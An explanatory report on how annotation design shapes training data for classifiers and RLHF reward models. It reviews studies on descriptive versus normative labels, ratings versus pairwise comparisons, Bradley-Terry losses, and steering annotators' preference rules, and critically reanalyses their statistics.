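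Balagopalan and colleagues found that using descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. These percentages look dramatic partly because the classifiers lose accuracy slowly as the data shrink, which is unsurprising when every object has 20 labels. For comments, switching ALBERT from descriptive to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and switching to the larger BERT raised it by 2.1%. The 2.1% figure is uncertain because which of the two models did better varied with the random starting point.

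Unlike the experiment with five layouts, this one found an advantage from matching the training labels to the test. The larger shifts in the labels help to explain the difference. By the δ² formula, a 7-point shift lowers accuracy by half a point, and a 20-point shift lowers it by 4 points. The formula does not fit the comments, where a shift of less than 8 points came with a loss of more than 5%. The shift may have been concentrated on borderline comments, where it does the most damage, or the result may partly reflect variation between runs.

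Accuracy and false-positive rates both depend on the cutoff, so they do not measure whether training on descriptive labels also changed how the models rank items. If the ranking is sound, a developer could collect a small set of normative labels and use it to choose a stricter cutoff. Otherwise, the model needs retraining. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on normative labels, or at least testing on them.

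### Patterns from the instruction examples

Instructions may also influence which examples end up in a dataset. In some projects, crowdworkers read a few samples from the researchers, then write questions as well as answer them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the samples shown to crowdworkers for 14 English benchmarks (standard test sets) for language understanding, looking for recurring phrases. On average, 73% of a benchmark's samples shared one dominant pattern, such as questions beginning "How long", and about 60% of the examples that crowdworkers then wrote followed the same pattern. In Quoref, which tests whether models can work out who or what a phrase refers to, questions asking for a name made up 36% of the samples and almost 60% of the collected data.

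This evidence is observational, because nobody assigned different samples to different groups of crowdworkers. Researchers presumably choose samples that are typical of the task, so the same phrases might have been common without them, though Parmar and colleagues consider that highly unlikely. They also ran a small test in which ten graduate students in language processing wrote questions with or without samples. For questions about the duration of events, 68% followed the "how long" pattern with samples and 38% without. For questions like those in Quoref, the figures were 32% and 8%. The samples probably influenced the writers, but with so few people the size of the effect is very uncertain. Some of the pattern also comes from the task itself, since 38% of the duration questions followed it without samples.

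Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the benchmarks, using only the examples that followed the dominant pattern. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the right answer a model finds with how much of its answer is right. The smaller models, mostly versions of Google's T5, averaged 55.9 on test questions that followed the pattern and 42.2 on the others. With the full training data, the averages were 56.4 and 52.4. Adding examples that broke the pattern helped mainly on questions that also broke it, as one would expect if the narrow training data had caused much of the gap. Some of the remaining 4-point gap may be because those questions are harder.

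DROP, a test of numerical reasoning for which the researchers used a different model, strongly influences these averages. Training only on the pattern gave scores of 75.7 and 31.8 on DROP. Without DROP, the average gap after this training falls from 13.7 points to 8.6.

Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to these patterns. Their averages include DROP for small models but not for large ones. On the six benchmarks that both sizes share, the conclusion still holds for T5, where the gap after training on all the data is 5.2 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. The conclusion does not hold for BART, the other model family they tested, where the gap after full training is 4.9 points at both sizes.

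## Ratings against comparisons in preference data

Balagopalan and colleagues changed what annotators had to decide. Developers who collect human judgments of chatbot answers can keep the question (how good is this answer?) the same and change only the form of the reply, which seems like a smaller change. Annotators can rate each answer, for example from 1 to 7, or compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. Reward models can learn from either ratings or comparisons. Comparisons are easier when an absolute score is hard to give, as with a poem, but a choice alone does not show how much better the preferred answer is.

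### Best-worst scaling

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two formats by having American crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases were. In the rating format, twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the comparison format, called best-worst scaling, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Those two picks show which term is more positive in five of the six possible pairs. With this method, a term's score is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

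Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured reliability by randomly splitting the annotations in half and correlating the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When the same worker rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

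Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with 30% as many annotations as the rating scale needed. The saving in effort is smaller because each best-worst annotation involves four terms. To reach that reliability, workers looked at each term 12 times, compared with 10 times on the rating scale. High reliability does not show that the scores are accurate, and the experiment did not include training a model on either set of scores.

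### How choices become scores

The formula introduced earlier for training reward models, P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If annotators choose A over B 75% of the time, the fitted difference in scores is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10. If they also choose B over C 75% of the time, the model scores A 2.20 above C and predicts that A will win 90% of their comparisons. Only differences between scores affect these predictions, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

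A reward model learns from comparisons by minimizing a loss, −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). With ratings, the loss is usually the squared difference between the predicted score and the annotator's score, which, unlike the comparison loss, teaches the model an absolute level.

Suppose a user asks how long to hard-boil an egg. Answer A is a friendly, well-organized paragraph that recommends 25 minutes. Answer B reads "About ten minutes." An annotator who sees A by itself finds it thorough and gives it 6 out of 7. Later she sees B by itself and gives it 5 because it is curt. When both appear on one screen, she notices that the times differ, looks up the correct time and chooses B.

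A reward model that fits her ratings exactly has r(A) = 6 and r(B) = 5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores would give her choice of B a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, so training on the choice would push A's score down and B's up. With only her choice to fit, there is no best-fitting lead, because the loss keeps falling as B's lead grows. If 60 of 100 annotators chose B, the best-fitting lead would be ln(60 / 40), or 0.41. A developer who used the two reward models to pick the better answer would get A from the one trained on ratings and B from the one trained on choices.

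Her ratings conflicted with her comparison because the screen with both answers gave her a clue that neither of the other screens contained, not because she was careless. But some conflicts like this are only noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, in the same format, and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time.

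### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. For 500 pairs of answers, one group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers rated each answer from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the two answers in each pair. Four workers judged each item. They combined three of the four judgments, took the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one, and checked whether the comparisons favored the same answer. They did the same for 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, as the annotator.

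They report that the formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs. This breakdown of their results shows that most of those disagreements were not reversals.

| Outcome | People (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Opposite winners | 14.2 | 8.9 |

The ties partly reflect the procedure. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among annotators, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did so here too, averages of 4.6 and 5.4 counted as equal. The comparison prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo did not offer a tie. The researchers asked it about each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if its choice changed with the order, which happened for 47.1% of pairs.

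Where both formats produced a winner, ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Across all verdicts, including ties, Cohen's kappa between the two formats is 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, calculated from the published percentages.

For people, though, the format may cause little of this disagreement. Different workers did the ratings and the comparisons, and people disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparison against the majority of the other three, with half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the human results in the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2, or 63.1%, so people using different formats agreed about as well as people using the same one.

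The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the 63.1% across formats combines three judgments on each side, which should be steadier than a single worker's vote. Two separate panels of three, both making comparisons, would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. The effect of the format would be the difference between that unknown rate and 63.1%, which could be far smaller than the headline figure suggests.

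Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflicts to what annotators pay attention to in each format. Their abstract says that people rated denser answers higher but favored accuracy when comparing. However, one of their examples shows the opposite. When the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question, raters marked down the longer answer for breaking the instructions, but two of three people who compared the answers preferred it. One found the shorter answer "kind of boring in comparison".

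In a further test, annotators scored both answers from 1 to 7 on the same screen. For 58% of pairs, the resulting verdicts differed from those based on separate ratings. This would suggest that seeing the answers together matters more than whether annotators give a number or choose between the answers, but the test lacks the same baseline.

### When the evaluation has a format too

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels for both because they had too few human labels, so this part of the study cannot show how the format of human labels affects a reward model. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human judges evaluated the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, by comparing or rating them. The resulting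 win rate counted ties as half a win.

When the judges compared answers, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, answers picked by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and answers picked by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1%. When the judges rated answers, the ratings-trained model's picks improved on ordinary answers by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model's picks by 4.3. The comparison-trained model therefore led by 5.9 points when judges made comparisons and trailed by 0.7 when they gave ratings.

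That is a swing of 6.6 points. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.1 points if there are no ties. If the four win rates are also independent, the standard error of the swing is about 4.2 points, so the human result is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Shared prompts and ties probably make the real uncertainty smaller, but the published figures do not allow a paired test.

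The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. The swing was 9.1 points when the researchers replaced the reward models with versions of RoBERTa, a smaller language model, and 2.3 points when they instead fine-tuned Alpaca on the picked answers. These repeats add limited evidence because GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the annotator. A reward model trained on its comparisons should do well when it also makes the comparisons in the evaluation.

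### Both formats from the same annotators

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided differences between groups of people by having the same annotators rate and compare answers. The annotators, hired through the data company Scale AI, first rated two answers to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not mark a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

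Here the formats agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the preference. Some of this agreement must come from the procedure, since someone who has just given an answer the higher score has a reason to prefer it. The comparisons still added information. About 27% of all pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of those, so roughly one pair in eight had a preference that the ratings did not show.

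Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of prompts where the model ranks the better answer higher, averaged over four categories.

| Annotators' answers | Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (helpfulness only) | Squared error | 93.0 |
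| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7 |

The last two losses use the strength m of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The margin version asks for a gap in scores that grows with m:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The scaled version multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times:

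loss = −m × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Once the data were matched, the format made almost no difference to the reward model, provided that the loss used all the information in the annotations. The best result with comparisons was 0.3 points below the result with ratings, whereas changing only the loss on the same comparisons moved the score by 1.2 points. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would have concluded that ratings were better by 1.5 points, but most of that gap disappears with a better loss.

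None of these differences is large compared with the likely error. If all the test cases counted equally, a score of 93 would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, which inflates all the scores. The training data were not perfectly matched either. Filtering removed pairs on which annotators disagreed, leaving 6,766 for training on comparisons, while the ratings model apparently learned from the full set of ratings.

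### Separating the answer from the loss

In most of this work, the response format and the training loss change together. Models are trained on ratings with a squared-error loss and on comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss, so either the format or the loss could explain a difference between the resulting models. Converting the ratings into winners and losers and training on both datasets with the same loss removes this confound. Both research teams did this in their appendices.

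Wang and colleagues used it to train chatbots as well as reward models. For the chatbots, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the table, "separate" means that each format had its own loss.

| Test | Loss | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RewardBench | Separate | 93.0 | 92.7 |
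| Wang and colleagues, RewardBench, starting from the ratings model | Same | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, AlpacaEval (judge compares) | Same | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, Arena Hard (judge compares) | Same | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, MT-Bench (judge scores from 1 to 10) | Same | 8.61 | 8.66 |
| Bansal and colleagues, RoBERTa, judge compares | Separate | 43.9 | 47.3 |
| Bansal and colleagues, RoBERTa, judge rates | Separate | 47.7 | 42.0 |
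| Bansal and colleagues, RoBERTa, judge compares | Same | 45 | 47.3 |
| Bansal and colleagues, RoBERTa, judge rates | Same | 46 | 42.0 |

Using the same loss for ratings and comparisons reduces the swing that Bansal and colleagues found from 9.1 points to 6.3. The drop suggests that the loss accounts for about a third of the swing and the annotations for the rest, but the margin of error is too wide to trust that division. Converting ratings to comparisons also puts ratings at a disadvantage because tied ratings produce no winner, so Bansal and colleagues had to discard 57.4% of their rated pairs.

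The second row is weaker evidence about format than it seems, because both of its models started from the model already trained on the ratings, so training on the converted ratings could add little. The gain from 93.0 to 93.7 does show that comparisons can improve a model already trained on ratings.

The AlpacaEval result is the strongest evidence that the annotators' answers had an effect. The gap of 7.8 points is 3.6 times its standard error, and both chatbots were trained with the same loss. On MT-Bench, the two scored nearly the same. In AlpacaEval and Arena Hard an LLM judge compares two answers, while in MT-Bench it scores one at a time. Training on comparisons therefore helped where the judge also compared answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' study. Training on the converted ratings lowered the original chatbot's AlpacaEval score from 38.1 to 32.6 but raised its MT-Bench score from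 8.22 to 8.61. The link to Bansal and colleagues' study is this report's own observation. The benchmarks also differ in their prompts, and MT-Bench has only 160, which may be too few to show a gap.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had an LLM annotator score answers from 0 to 9, either one at a time or two together, and trained chatbots on 30,000 of the resulting pairs with the same DPO loss. Chatbots trained on answers scored one at a time averaged 43.45 across five benchmarks, against 41.47 for those trained on answers scored together. Nearly half of that gap comes from MT-Bench, but one-at-a-time scoring was ahead on the other four too, including Arena Hard. Because the annotator gave scores in both conditions, the experiment tests only the effect of showing answers together, and only on an LLM annotator. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers at once overloads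 the annotator, which may not be true of people.

### Ties, scales and position

Bansal and colleagues let annotators call a tie but asked them to do so sparingly, and 30.9% of the combined verdicts were ties. Wang and colleagues left the option out to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Even so, 22% of the pairs averaged out to no preference, and they dropped those pairs before training. Neither team randomly assigned people to screens with and without a tie option, so comparing the two rates can't isolate the option's effect.

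A forced choice also needs a rule for equally good answers. Wang and colleagues told annotators to prefer the shorter one, which biases the labels toward brevity. The chatbot trained on comparisons gave slightly shorter answers than the one trained on converted ratings (1,502 characters on average, against 1,609), although other differences in the data could explain that.

Discarding ties is not necessary. As *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes, Nakano and colleagues kept them by averaging the loss for the two possible choices:

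loss for a tie = −½ ln P(A preferred to B) − ½ ln P(B preferred to A)

If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the reward model's cross-entropy loss on it is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers have equal scores, and rises to 1.13 when the scores are 2 apart. Training on ties therefore teaches the model to keep the scores close. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties, arguing that a model cannot learn from them, and this removed almost half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons.

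Later work gives some support for recording how strong a preference is. In *ResponseRank* (2025), reward models that also learned preference strength scored 3.0 points higher on RewardBench than plain Bradley-Terry models. *ResponseRank* measured strength by how much annotators agreed with one another, so developers can get it without adding buttons to the screen. The time annotators took did not work as a substitute.

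Recent evidence on rating scales mostly concerns how people use them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality using both ratings and comparisons. On a five-point scale, one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Comparisons reduce the effect of these differences because a harsh judge and a generous one can still pick the same winner, and the experts' rankings agreed more closely when they compared. However, the experts also differed in how often they declared ties, with rates from 0% to 25.7%. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5, and their votes clustered at the two ends. A longer scale adds little if people use it as a yes/no question, but neither result shows how changing the number of points would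 affect a reward model.

Even when annotators use a rating scale well, their ratings may not measure what the squared-error loss assumes. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that an answer rated 5 is not literally five times as good as one rated 1. It proposes asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, so that training can weigh one large improvement against several small ones. But what people will pay also depends on how much money they have.

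The order of the answers may also affect comparisons. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap too large to be chance in a dataset of this size. The researchers suggest that a recency effect may be the cause, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Helpfulness ratings favored the second answer by a similar margin (39.3% against 33.9%), so the comparison question itself did not create the skew. But annotators rated both answers in the same task, so position could have affected the ratings too. Randomizing the order of each pair and recording it would separate the two explanations.

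## Changing what annotators are asked and taught about preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system with a reward model. To learn that model from people's comparisons, a developer has to assume a rule that links what people value to what they choose. The rule can be simple when people compare two chatbot answers, because they judge each answer as a whole. When they compare two short clips of a robot or a game character, they might judge what happened in the clip or how well it sets up what comes next. If the assumed rule is wrong, the reward model won't accurately reflect what people value. Researchers usually look for a better rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people choose.

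### Partial return and regret

Most RLHF research assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. A rival rule says that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible play. If V is the most that can still be earned from a given position, and every move has a predictable result, then

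regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Suppose a delivery van is on a straight road, six squares from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the destination adds 50 and ends the trip. The two squares behind the van each hold a coin worth 1 point, which the van can collect once. Its best plan is to drive straight to the destination for 50 − 6 = 44 points. Two clips show three moves each.

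| Clip | Partial return | Most the van can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, over both coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 9 = 41 | 44 − 40 = 4 |
| Forward | −3 | 50 − 3 = 47 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

The backward clip is 2 points better by partial return, but the forward clip is 4 points better by regret. Under the logistic formula used in Bradley-Terry, the chance that someone prefers the backward clip is 88% if they judge by partial return and 2% if they judge by regret.

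When moves have random results, a third measure, the change in expected return, differs from regret because it includes the effect of luck. Two people who each buy a lottery ticket make the same poor decision, so their regret is equal, but the change in expected return is higher for the one who wins.

### Three ways to steer annotators

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant how points worked in a delivery game much like the example, in which hitting a sheep lost 50 points. The researchers knew these true rewards but hid them from the learning algorithm. Participants then compared pairs of clips, each up to three moves long.

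In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's score and others saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers. Developers could not use this method in practice, because it requires already knowing the rewards they are trying to infer from annotators' choices.

The second experiment trained people, with practice and feedback, to calculate one of the two quantities and base their choices on it. A follow-up trained people in the delivery game, then tested them in a space game with different points.

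The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The version aimed at partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one aimed at regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, and used the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to try to steer people toward the change in expected return.

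The table shows the percentage of choices that the target rule predicted correctly. The last column shows whether reward functions learned from the steered choices led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's choices.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (steered / control) | Control (%) | Steered (%) | Near-optimal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6 | 75.3 | More often |
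| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9 | 75.8 | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7 | 75.5 | Less often |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8 | 75.4 | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0 | 86.3 | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9 | 72.6 | More often |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8 | 65.2 | More often |
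| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9 | 68.7 | More often |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8 | 69.4 | More often |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9 | 61.2 | Mixed |

Showing annotators the quantity had a large effect, but the groups did not judge the same mix of clips. A second round of data collection used pairs in which one clip ended early. These pairs made up 46% of the partial-return group's choices, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's, and they may be easier to predict. Even if the rules predicted all of them correctly, giving the control group the same mix as the other groups would have raised its two figures only to about 65% and 67%, so the difference in mix can't explain the whole effect.

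Training clearly moved people toward partial return, but the evidence that it moved them toward regret is much weaker. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0025 for the rise from 68.8% to 75.4%, but recalculating it from the printed percentages and numbers of choices gives about 0.02, even if every choice is treated as independent. Each person made about 50 choices, and if differences between people account for 5% of the variance, the rise for regret is only about 1.2 standard errors, while the rise for partial return is still 3.9.

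The people who had learned about partial return also had to say which path had the highest "score so far", while the control group said which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the question, and someone who correctly answers the question about scores may not be expressing a preference.

Exclusions after random assignment complicate the comparison further. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended in the worst outcome. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret lessons may have taught the game better. The researchers argue that better understanding can't be the main explanation, because each group's choices fit its own target rule best. However,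 the regret group's choices also fit partial return better than the control group's did, as one would expect if that group understood the game better.

In the new game, the regret lessons had no effect on the fit. People taught about regret found it harder to focus than those taught about partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty), and the researchers suspect mental overload. The control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

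Changing only the question had the smallest effects. The 10-point rise for partial return is 3.2 standard errors if all choices are independent, but about 1.7 with the same 5% allowance for differences between people. Matching the clips across groups could recover some precision, but nine people per group is still very few. The question about decision-making did not make choices match regret more often, perhaps because people already tend to judge decisions when asked which path they prefer.

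The question for the tunnel game brought choices significantly closer to regret on a measure based on the probability of each choice, but not significantly closer to its intended target. The researchers had chosen the questions for the earlier experiment by voting among themselves on which seemed most likely to work. The tunnel result is a good reason to test a new question on annotators before relying on it.

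### Better-fitting answers and better reward functions

To test the learned reward functions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split each group's choices into equal parts and fitted a reward function to each part. They then calculated the best way to drive under that function and scored the driving with the true rewards. They counted driving as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. They graphed how often the driving was near-optimal and judged the differences by eye, without a significance test. As with the classifiers for the five layouts, using ten random seeds doesn't account for chance in who the annotators were.

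The rate of near-optimal driving did not always rise with the fit. Training annotators toward partial return raised the fit by 22 points, but the reward functions led to near-optimal driving less often. The regret question and the regret lessons for the new game did not improve the fit, but near-optimal driving became more common in both cases. Either the labels improved in a way the fit does not measure, or the differences between the graphs are partly noise.

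The researchers convincingly explain at least part of the failure with partial return. If both clips have three moves, adding the same constant to the reward for every move changes both sums equally, so the algorithm can't infer the constant from the choices. But the constant can change how the van should drive. If the learned reward for an ordinary move is +1 instead of −1, driving around forever yields more reward than reaching the destination. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can rule this out, and 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind. When the researchers added 50 more, with labels calculated from the true rewards, near-optimal driving became more common for every group. A developer who steers annotators toward a rule therefore also has to choose comparisons that the algorithm can learn from under that rule.

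### What people believe about the agent

Regret assumes that the agent acts perfectly after the clip ends, but annotators may doubt that it can. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an annotator who expects the car to swerve should prefer the longer one.

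They used videos from a driving simulator to test whether such beliefs affect choices. Before labeling, one randomly assigned group watched a car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives over the same route, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more cautious. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it.

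People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015 after correction for three comparisons). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would give more cautious answers on average about 66% of the time, ignoring ties (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Judging by this effect size and the overall test (p = 0.033), the corrected p-value is probably closer to 0.03, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, so we can't tell whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe drive made them less so, or both.

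The analysis may also exaggerate the effect. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and Dandekar and colleagues randomly dropped eight of those to leave 46 in each group. They counted only the answers that people marked as "extremely confident". But the videos could affect confidence as well as preference. If seeing a crash makes people surer of their cautious choices and less sure of their fast ones, keeping only the confident answers would create a difference between the groups even if nobody's choice changed. Analyzing all the answers would avoid this problem.

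The researchers checked whether the videos had changed people's beliefs about the car by asking which skills it still needed to learn and having GPT-4 rate the safety concerns in their replies. The crash group's replies scored lower. This supports the intended explanation, although some people may just have been describing the crash they had seen.

The researchers studied the consequences in a simulation rather than by training a model on these human choices. An agent on a grid made random moves at a fixed rate, and an artificial labeler assumed a rate that could be right or wrong. Assuming the correct rate usually helped, but not always. When the agent moved randomly 50% of the time, labels based on the correct rate gave an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect play. When it moved randomly only 10% of the time, assuming perfect play did better than assuming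 the correct rate (3.11 against 1.47).

### Preferences that the question produces

Steering assumes that annotators have values to express. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators have no opinion until they are asked for one, as survey researchers have long found. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer: non-attitudes, which have no preference behind them; constructed preferences, which annotators assemble on the spot from whatever comes to mind; and artifacts, which reflect confusion or a poorly designed task. They want developers to find out which kind of answer they have collected before deciding how to combine annotators' answers.

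In PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same model's identical response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference.

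These counts can't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They also classified a case as a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about its content, so it is unsurprising that they put every inconsistent greeting in that category. They matched ratings by prompt, response and model, but not by the earlier conversation, which could give someone a reason to rate the same response differently.

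Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey on framing. Fifteen people rated how harmful it would be to answer each request in two pairs, and the requests in each pair differed only in wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was significant for one of them (p = 0.025). Two of the 15 people (about 13%) changed at least one rating by 15 points or more.

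Those numbers are barely consistent. An average of 17.7 with the reported standard deviation of 11.5 implies that one pair shifted by about 26 points. If only two people moved by 15 points or more, the average could reach 26 only if those two people crossed the whole scale and everyone else moved by almost 15.

The wording of the requests may also have changed their meaning. One asked how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its partner asked for "detailed steps" and left out that reassurance. The same pair appears in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The average ratings from 90 people differed by only 1.1 points between the two requests, although 22% of them rated the two more than 30 points apart.

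These shifts came from rewording the item that people rated, not the question they answered. The survey also included PRISM-style items, one of which changed "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?", but the researchers do not report the effect of that change.

In their best-known result, they report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This wasn't an experiment on the instrument either. The researchers took existing ratings, divided annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, and compared the verdicts of small random panels from different pools. In an appendix, they report 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Removing a random half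 of the annotators would also flip some close verdicts, and they don't report that baseline.

The inconsistency score is questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully rates five prompts on one theme at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 can therefore appear less consistent than someone who rates all five at 95. Ratings near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which may partly explain why annotators scored as consistent rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this difference as evidence that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive.

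### Objections to the diagnosis

One of several objections Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each annotator a separate error rate. They reply that a missing preference and an unstable one need different treatment, and that the errors lean in one direction. The first reply is stronger, because the second depends on the questionable inconsistency score.

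Another objection is that annotators were not paying attention. The researchers answer that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies with the content. But someone can pass a check and still click carelessly through a greeting, so carelessness remains a plausible explanation for the "Hello" case.

Others say that current methods work well enough, that errors average out over many labels, or that human feedback will matter less as developers turn to automatic checks and synthetic data. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how common the problem is, or whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. They expect human judgment to remain important for safety and personalization. In response to the objection that diagnostics cost too much, they estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.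 Repeating items can reveal unstable answers, but it misses annotators who consistently misread the question.

### Does steering improve measurement?

The best argument for steering is that it can move a difficult calculation from people to the algorithm. In the van example, an annotator who reports that the backward clip earned more points is providing information about what coins and moves are worth, not recommending that the van drive backward. The algorithm can then use that information to work out that driving forward is the better plan. If the algorithm interprets her answer by the rule she used, steering changes how she expresses her values but not the values themselves.

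This works only if the algorithm can predict later consequences and annotators can ignore them. The lessons on partial return told people not to choose a path on the grounds that it might lead to a higher score later. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, these people averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned about regret. The labels don't show that disagreement. If the algorithm also ignores later consequences, the designer has effectively decided that they don't matter.

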